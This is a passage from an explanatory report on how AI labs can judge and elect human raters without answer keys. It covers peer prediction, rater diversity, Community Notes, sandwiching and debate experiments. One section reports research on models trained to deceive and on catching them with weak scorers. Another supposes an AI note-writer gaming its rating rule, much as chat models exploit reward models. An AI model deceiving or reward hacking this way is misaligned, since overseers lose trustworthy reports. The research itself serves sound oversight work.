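The rule depends on honest replies to both questions. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, is a way to reward them. It scores each person's prediction for accuracy, and it scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the votes to its predicted share (a geometric average of everyone's predictions). In the Philadelphia model, "no" scores ln(0.333 / 0.180) = 0.62 and "yes" scores ln(0.667 / 0.807) = −0.19. Honesty raises a person's expected score because their own opinion is a small piece of evidence that the opinion is common, so they should expect it to be more common than other people predict. The proof requires a large group who start from the same beliefs, update them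 correctly and expect one another to be honest. If everyone gives the same empty answer and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. It also had the highest kappa in all seven studies, including one in which dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. The rule helped with art prices because most people guess low for a work they don't recognise. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect accepted the higher price once about 25% of the professionals voted for it.

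On general-knowledge questions, the rule cut errors by only 14%. For most of those questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could seldom pick an answer other than the majority's. In MIT's *Better wisdom from crowds* (2017), the economist Aurélien Baillon warns that if people have no idea what others think and predict 50/50, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

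### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters face the same problem with questions about the distant future, or about what a policy would have done. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records, dividing them into two separate groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the other group consists of careful forecasters, a person's best guess at its median should be the answer they reach by working through the question carefully themselves.

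The empty equilibrium is a danger here too. Suppose three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only the last option remains an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number.

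They then tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, to see how much it reduced accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which awarded prizes for the best Brier scores, for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the lottery group's average. Lower is better.

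| Prize for | Middle estimates only | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting the outcome when only the middle estimates were scored, and slightly worse when the full ranges were scored (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on what happened. When no answer is available, each group can only try to predict the other, and this experiment did not test that situation.

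A second study did use two groups in this way. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how various policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams' forecasts converged, and the researchers consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight. They couldn't check those recommendations against outcomes, though, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues also recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

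### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that uses its own final price as the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see the earlier predictions and state a new probability. After each prediction, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. Each trader then receives a payment under Hanson's market scoring rule, except that the last prediction, r, replaces the outcome:

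b × [ r·ln(new / old) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − new) / (1 − old)) ]

With b = 100, a trader who raises the probability from 50% to 80% gains 33 points if the last prediction is 90% and loses 50 if it is 30%.

A trader could try to profit by misleading whoever trades last. To prevent this, the last few traders receive a flat fee instead of being scored, so every scored trader is followed by several others. If those later traders bring enough information of their own, one false report has little effect on the final price. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when enough traders separate each scored trader from the end. Everyone repeating the first price is also an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty because scored traders earn nothing if the price doesn't move.

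The proof assumes that traders are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each trader has some private information, and that the traders' information is independent given the truth. Physicians who learned from the same textbook violate that last condition. The designers had not yet tried the market on people, and they called doing so the most important next step.

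*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers this design closer to peer prediction than to a market. It is more sceptical of settling an ordinary market at its final price, because the contract then has no underlying value and is a bubble. One replication project settled its market this way after long delays, and its prices had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had expected real replications to decide their bets, so this result is little evidence of how accurate a market would be if traders knew that the final price would settle their bets.

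### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

The methods described so far try to make judges honest. A laboratory that already trusts its judges to try their best may only want to know which are most accurate. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) suggests choosing the judges who agree most with the others.

On yes-or-no items, a judge who is right with probability p agrees with a colleague who is right with probability c at a rate of

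pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

if their errors are independent. This is the formula for a model's measured accuracy against an imperfect judge, with a colleague in place of the reference. The difference between two judges' rates of agreement with the same colleague is (p₁ − p₂)(2c − 1). If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with them on 74% of items, and one with 70% accuracy on 62%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the order reverses, to 42% and 46%. Ranking judges by agreement therefore works only if the pool as a whole is right more than half the time.

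Kurvers and colleagues checked this on two medical datasets in which later tests or follow-up had established the truth. In one, 101 radiologists read 155 mammograms, and in the other, 40 dermatologists judged 108 images of skin lesions. The rank correlation between physicians' agreement with colleagues and their own accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists. It was 0.84 for forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. In all of these datasets, 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out a group of better judges. According to a forecaster's account in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 resolved questions to tell skill from luck, so agreement could give a laboratory a usable first ranking much sooner.

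However, agreement identified the people who knew better only on cases that most people got right. It can also fail if some judges share errors that the others don't make, as judges who trained together might.

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) estimated more about each judge from the same kind of evidence. The study asked 376 people for the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Its method works like Dawid–Skene but uses probabilities instead of votes, so it gives less weight to someone whose "90%" turns out to mean little more than "60%".

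| Method, with 50 or more ratings per claim | Known answers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 0 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 0 | about 70% |
| Average of the ratings, as log-odds | 0 | 77% |
| The same, after correcting each person's calibration | 600 | 82% |
| Joint estimate of claims and people | 0 | 83% |

The joint estimate did as well without any known answers as a simpler correction did with 600. But its probabilities were too extreme, because it treats people's errors as independent and so counts shared evidence many times. Stinson and colleagues needed about 100 claims with known answers to correct this. A laboratory can therefore rank its judges without known answers, but it still needs a small set of them to find out how much to trust the combined result.

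### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen on using peer prediction to supervise AI, uses a puzzle from a 1982 US college entrance exam about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and the exam's own writers got it wrong. The puzzle illustrates how better-informed judges can predict the answers of less-informed ones, but not the other way round. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can still predict that most people will say 3, while people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4.

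Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this idea to language models. Several models answer the same question and show their reasoning. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that provided the help is scored by the increase in log-probability, just as Ruth was scored for helping to predict Omar. The researchers repeat this for every pair of models. They prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest expected score. If the starting beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large and varied groups.

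Researchers tested the score on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size). In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. A model with 135 million parameters did the scoring. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

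Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Model judges that graded the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the gap widened, and still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger. They suggest that a weak scorer can't work out the answer alone, so its predictions depend more on the answer it has just read, and a misleading answer harms them more. The trend also appeared with a model whose ordinary training on human feedback had taught it to mislead people.

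The paper's appendix contains less encouraging results. The score is much better at comparing models than at checking individual answers. Its correlation with whether an answer was correct was 0.19 with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Averaged by subject, scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Results also varied between pairs of models. One small scorer ranked the honest copy higher on 80% of questions, while another did so on 44%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with the much stronger models of late 2026.

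### When most judges share an error

Suppose that 100 physicians grade an answer that recommends the dangerous dose. Twenty have read the new trial and say "dangerous", and the other 80 say "safe". The 80 expect 95% of their colleagues to say "safe". The 20 know that few people have read the trial, so they expect 85%. These are the average scores for each answer, using Ruth and Omar's payments for peer prediction:

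| | Says "dangerous" | Says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with colleagues | 19% | 80% |
| Peer prediction | −7.4 | +0.9 |
| Bayesian truth serum | +1.17 | −0.15 |

Scoring judges by agreement or simple peer prediction rewards the error. The truth serum rewards the physicians who read the trial. The surprisingly popular rule picks "dangerous" because 20% gave that answer, while people predicted that only 7% would.

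Reciprocal scoring also rewards the error. A physician who knows about the trial and expects the other group to have missed it wins by predicting "safe". Karger and colleagues discuss this problem and recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A large team therefore helps with an obscure article, but much less when everyone on it reads the same things. In a self-resolving market with b = 100, a trader who moves the probability of "safe" from 90% to 10% loses 176 points if later traders move it back to 90% before the close. The trader profits only if the others take the move as a sign that someone knows something.

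The joint estimate used by Stinson and colleagues could side with the 20 if their other grades showed them to be far more reliable. But even if the 20 were right 95% of the time and the other 80 only 70%, "safe" would still win, because the log-odds weights would total 59 for "dangerous" and 68 for "safe". Confidence doesn't help either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) found that people's confidence reflects how widely others share their answer, not whether it is right, so following the more confident of two people made decisions worse when most people were wrong.

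Tests on language models gave mixed results. When a 7-billion-parameter scorer rated answers from four copies of one model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the copies were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter scorer sometimes still gave the honest copy a higher score when it was outnumbered three to one. The deceptive copies had been told to deceive. Models that have all learned the same outdated fact would be a harder case, because an answer that repeats the fact helps to predict the other models' answers.

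The surprisingly popular rule also has weaknesses. If the 20 physicians assumed that most colleagues had read the trial, and predicted only 10% for "safe", the average prediction would drop to 78% and the rule would pick "safe". The rule can also pick a discredited claim. If 10% of physicians believe the claim and the average prediction is 3%, it counts as surprisingly popular. A laboratory should therefore use the rule to choose which items to investigate, and ask the minority for their evidence before changing a label. The panel also needs to be large enough. If one physician in five has read the trial, a random panel of five has a 33% chance of including none of them, in which case no scoring method can reveal the error.

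## Who should be in the rater pool when the question is partly one of values?

A physician who hasn't read the trial on the dangerous dose would probably change their grade after reading it, but no amount of reading would resolve a disagreement about values.

### Mistakes and differences in values

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The groups are small and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

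Some of the 35 who said "safe" may have made a mistake, either because they didn't know that mobs hanged Black Americans from such trees or because they clicked through without reading. A laboratory can check for these mistakes by explaining the term, asking for a reason or repeating the item a week later. But one rater may know the history and still see a harmless misunderstanding by a machine, while another thinks no product should respond cheerfully to a mention of racist murder. More facts won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how much the offence matters.

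In practice, the two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate. The conversation comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings released by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*. They removed 19 of the original 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that they still can't fully distinguish sincere differences of belief from disagreement caused by errors or badly designed questions.

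Accuracy can't settle a disagreement about values because someone would have to write the answer key, and the key would reflect that person's values. Seed questions would then show only which raters agree with that person. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, this doesn't help a laboratory that has no agreed way to check them.

A laboratory can still ask whether its raters represent the people the model will affect. It can also test whether a rater gives the same verdict when an item is reworded. Finally, it can state whose view counts and why, so that people can dispute the reason. It might give Black raters more weight on the lynching conversation because they are most likely to be hurt by it, or count all users equally because they all use the product.

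It also helps to replace "Is this harmful?" with a more exact question whose answer can mostly be checked, such as "Does this break our written policy?" or "What share of American adults would object?" The right raters depend on the question. In DICES, in-house safety experts and a crowd labelled the same 350 conversations, and the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". These experts help write the company's rating guidelines, so they are the natural judges of whether a reply breaks them. A broad sample of the public is a better guide to whether people would object.

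### How developers have chosen preference raters

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from the preferences of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured how well candidates handled sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement. Such a test removes careful people whose values differ from the researchers', as well as people who are careless. The screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, slightly less than the 77% among a separate group who had not taken the test.

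The paper acknowledges that the model learned the preferences of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most comparisons had only one labeller. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, so their own preferences also shaped the labels. Workers may also hide their disagreement. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest one could cost them money.

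By 2025, some developers were consulting much larger groups. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who ranked sets of four possible answers to contested prompts. A model also ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

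OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants influenced the written rules but did not become the raters who supply training labels. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Meta consulted even more people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each. The researchers found that a varied pool of raters is not enough if the answers they rate are all alike. For example, if a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some raters would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, but their choices can't show this if all four candidate replies are secular.

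When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a reply expressing traditional values. Asking for four replies representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Replies from one model prompted this way were better for teaching other models varied preferences than ordinary replies from 21 models. Meta then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

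### What changes when the pool changes

The lynching conversation shows how much the choice of raters can matter for a single item. If a laboratory drew three raters at random from a large group like the White raters in DICES, a majority would call the conversation unsafe about 30% of the time. With three raters from a group like the Black raters, the figure would be 78%.

Rater differences across the whole of DICES are less simple. In one part, the same 104 Americans rated all 350 conversations. In the other, a pool of 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Homan and colleagues analysed both parts and found no clear effect of race or gender alone after accounting for other characteristics, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South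 Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. Some of these groups had no more than about two dozen people. The analysis also found a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear because the text says older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and a figure caption says the opposite.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate the replies. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But random groups of 100 people also ranked the leading models quite differently, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

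The researchers then simulated letting different groups from the American sample choose one model for everybody. They took the model each group rated highest and checked how well it suited other people. All-male groups chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. All-White groups did slightly better than representative ones for the whole sample but worse for people who weren't White, so a good average can hide a loss for a minority. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite among the four on offer only 45% of the time.

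Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had trained one on everyone's PRISM ratings and another to adapt to each person's own. On a 100-point scale, people rated the first 4.3 points above a generic model and the second 5.8 points above. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without personalisation. The experiment had no chatbot trained on a narrow group's ratings, so it can't show whether the variety of raters helped or whether any extra feedback would have helped as much.

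Both of these chatbots also flattered users more and wrote longer replies, and people tended to prefer long replies. Once the researchers accounted for length, the advantage of the chatbot trained on pooled ratings shrank considerably. Training on ratings from a representative pool can therefore still give a model bad habits if most members reward them. Participants' own scores and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. When GPT-4o read the same conversations and played the part of each participant, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

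In a larger comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, age had the strongest influence on people's preferences among models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so benefits if developers want more varied samples. These differences may have more to do with style than with values, because participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner.

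Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their countries, and found eight among 1,062 candidates. They grouped countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, security, personal freedom and other topics. In six datasets, these groups helped predict safety ratings even after controlling for characteristics such as age and gender. They estimate that raters who don't represent these cultures would label about 10% of items safe even though people from at least one of the groups would consider them unsafe.

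Yet culture and demographics each explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, on average. Most of the differences were between people within the same group. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), in which 550 raters chose between two actions in a range of scenarios, similarly found that demographic groups favoured actions showing a given trait about equally often, although groups with equal averages can still disagree about particular scenarios. A laboratory that fills quotas for age, race and country may therefore miss much of the variety in people's values. It could ask raters about their values directly, which Saakyan and colleagues note is more informative but expensive.

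### Balanced laypeople and political experts

Political balance can also make a group more accurate when the question is factual. Suppose an article deserves an accuracy score of 4 out of 7, but Democrats rate it one point too high and Republicans one point too low. A group with equal numbers of each will average 4, while a group that is 80% Democrats will average 4.6.

In 2021, Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested politically balanced groups on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the articles, while 1,128 American laypeople judged them from little more than the headline and first sentence. The average rating of 10 to 15 laypeople, balanced between the parties, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. That was not a very high standard, because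 the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at only about 0.62.

Laypeople did less well on fresh news in another 2021 study. William Godel and colleagues had laypeople and professionals judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, and the crowds of laypeople did not match the professionals. The crowds did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics, but that group does not represent the public.

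The company Forum AI relies on experts instead. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, who all work at the company, interviewed senior figures from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and turned their reasoning into written standards for judging AI answers about the news. Other experts then applied the standards, and engineers adjusted a model judge until it reproduced the experts' labels.

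Two experts judged whether answers were politically neutral, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The model judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the final expert labels. F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Experts agreed less on which way the biased answers leaned, with an alpha of 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. A senior expert settled ordinary disputes. For deeper disagreements, the company asked a larger group, and took a majority vote if that group couldn't agree.

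The company also compared its judge with AI agents that had written their own rules for spotting bad sources. Its judge agreed with the experts more closely (a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents). But the agents had never seen the experts' labels, and the experts' categories determined which sources counted as bad. The comparison shows that a model follows the experts' standards better once it knows them, but not whether those standards are right.

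Some of the standards are value judgments. For instance, an answer that argues one side of an issue counts as neutral if the user asked for that, and a refusal counts as a failure. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could choose different standards and that an equally qualified panel might set different targets. They chose experts from across the political spectrum partly so that people on all sides would trust the results. Having a politically balanced group of laypeople label the same answers would show whether the experts' idea of neutrality matches the public's.

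### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach to political balance. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Nobody has to state their politics, because the software works out people's viewpoints from their past ratings. The core of the published method predicts each rating as

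rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal across viewpoints. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software fits these values to all the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty is heavier on i_n than on the viewpoint terms, so a note can't easily earn a high i_n with support from only one side. In the basic version, X shows a note if its i_n is at least 0.40.

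Suppose that 100 equally generous people rate two notes. From earlier ratings, the software has put 90 of them at a viewpoint of +1 and 10 at −1. With μ = 0.3 and no penalty, the results are:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 80% | 100% |
| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 80% | 20% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 80% | 92% |
| Slant, f_n | 0 | 0.4 |
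| Appeal across viewpoints, i_n | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A simple vote would favour Note B, but the rule shows only Note A. The larger side can't win by numbers alone.

The drawback is that roughly nine in ten proposed notes never appear. Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to appear, even when they are correct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had proposed notes that it considered accurate. For 74% of the posts, X did not show those notes to all users. Notes that do appear often arrive after a post has already spread widely. Organised users could also copy the other side's ratings for a while to appear to share its viewpoint, then use that false appearance of agreement across viewpoints to get a note shown.

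A laboratory that wants to label AI outputs this way faces two further problems. The rule can't detect a mistake that both sides share. It also protects only the viewpoints on its main scale, which reflects whatever divides raters most. If party politics divides them most, a small minority's objection to the lynching conversation could have little effect when both parties' supporters mostly find it harmless.

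In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI programs write notes. People still rated the notes, and the same rule decided which ones appeared. Researchers who helped design the arrangement had warned that AI writers might produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or more notes than people could rate. In a three-month field test of one AI writer, raters with different political views scored its notes higher on average than notes that people wrote on the same posts.

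This suggests that a model can find wording acceptable to both sides. But raters can find a note helpful without checking its sources, so a high score does not prove the note is accurate. A model trained to maximise the score could learn to write whatever both sides readily believe, much as a chat model learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes. X would have to fact-check a random sample of published notes to find out whether this was happening.

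### Do moral credentials help?

If cardiologists should grade answers about the heart, perhaps moral philosophers should grade answers about right and wrong. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman could not test whether philosophers' moral answers were correct, so they tested whether irrelevant details changed them.

A 2012 study varied the order of well-known moral puzzles. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. The order influenced professional philosophers at least as much as other people, and it even affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

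A second study, in 2015, also varied the wording. If a disease threatens 600 people, a plan that saves 200 for certain is the same as one under which 400 die, but people like it better when it is described as saving 200. Philosophers were as susceptible to this as academics from other fields. Asking them to pause and consider other descriptions of the case didn't make them less susceptible, and neither did expertise in the issues involved.

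A philosophy degree therefore doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts on such cases, and a lab that wants consistent raters has to test them. It should also show items to different raters in different orders, so that order effects don't bias all the labels in the same direction. These studies measured quick verdicts on short puzzles, not the quality of philosophers' arguments. Philosophers may still be good at finding contradictions in a draft policy or stating the reasons for and against it, even if their votes deserve no extra weight.

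### Keeping the spread or settling on one label

Munir and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating disagreement as noise. Under majority rule, the lynching conversation that 61 of 104 raters called "unsafe" gets the same label as if all 104 had. Someone with only that label can't later find out which raters objected or apply a different rule. InstructGPT's researchers suggested also using the lost information to train models that adapt to the values of different groups.

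Developers also have good reasons to want one label. A chatbot has to give some reply, and a safety test needs a pass/fail rule. If a laboratory keeps every rating, it also keeps those of people who misread the question. Separate models for separate groups don't solve the problem when a reply can harm someone other than the user. Goldfarb and colleagues chose single labels to give a model judge a clear target, but they accept that this hides real ambiguity and plan to mark contested cases in future.

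A laboratory can preserve disagreement among raters and still reach decisions by storing every rating, along with the rater's reason and relevant background, and applying a published rule only when it needs a decision. It could train a reward model to predict what share of raters will object to a reply, then decide separately how large a share is acceptable. That limit could be lower for a children's tutor than for a research tool for historians.

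Rejecting any reply that a majority of at least one group considers unsafe could protect minorities, but with few raters per group, some replies would be rejected by chance. Suppose there are ten groups with ten raters each, and only 30% of people in every group would object to a reply. A majority of raters in at least one group would still object 38% of the time. With 40 raters per group, this falls to about 2%, but each reply then needs 400 ratings.

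No laboratory can afford that for every item. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, but that trained models could help identify the items on which those raters would disagree. A laboratory could send those items to a large, varied pool and use a few raters for the rest. It should also send the large pool a random sample of the items the model did not flag, since the model may miss offences that rarely appear in its training data.

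## What can human judges still establish when the model knows more than they do?

A more diverse group of raters can't settle a factual question that none of them can answer. Laboratories will face more of these questions as models improve, because their judges will have to grade answers they could not have written.

### Non-experts supervise, experts hold the answers

To test how well people supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers choose questions on which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants question the model and settle on an answer, which researchers check against the experts' answers. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. GPQA suits these experiments because experts do much better on it than skilled non-experts.

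Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early version in 2022. Participants answered questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a test about long stories that they didn't have time to read in full. People who could chat with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought this was partly because participants cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

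In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

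That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a participant knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so she scores 47.5% alone. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses her own answer where she has one and copies the model elsewhere, she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, but she hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer. If the model instead knows everything she knows and gets 90% of the other questions right, it scores 93% alone, and she scores the same with its help.

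The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants worked this way, since people may also write more messages when a question is hard. It also doesn't explain the gains on QuALITY, where participants hadn't read the whole story and so could seldom know the answer in advance. On that test, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy, and people may have learned something by questioning the model.

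In a small experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69%. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, reached 73%.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

Reviewers at a laboratory often see the model's answer before they judge it, and they know that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues reproduced this situation in their main experiment. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, a participant went through these steps:

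1. The participant stated how likely each option was to be right.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. One group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

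GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. Participants finished at 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it, which is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never discredit a right one. A person who finds no problem should raise their confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60), or 83%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 50%, because confidence in the 40% that are exposed should drop to zero. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests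 that participants gave too much weight to anything that supported GPT-4.

Participants did become less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research had some use. GPT-4 also made only twelve mistakes, and some of those may have been on questions where a web search is misleading. Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions for these twelve would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so GPT-4 was evidently bad at guiding people to its own mistakes. Specialists reviewing answers in their own field might do better than these freelancers, and the experiment tested only one simple form of help.

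### Judging a debate

No one pointed out GPT-4's mistakes to these participants. In a debate, the opposing AI system has an incentive to do so.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments on debate. Short debates did not help people answer QuALITY questions. In a later study, where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether it is right or wrong.

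Their own experiments involved 507 participants and ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

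| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of judges, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

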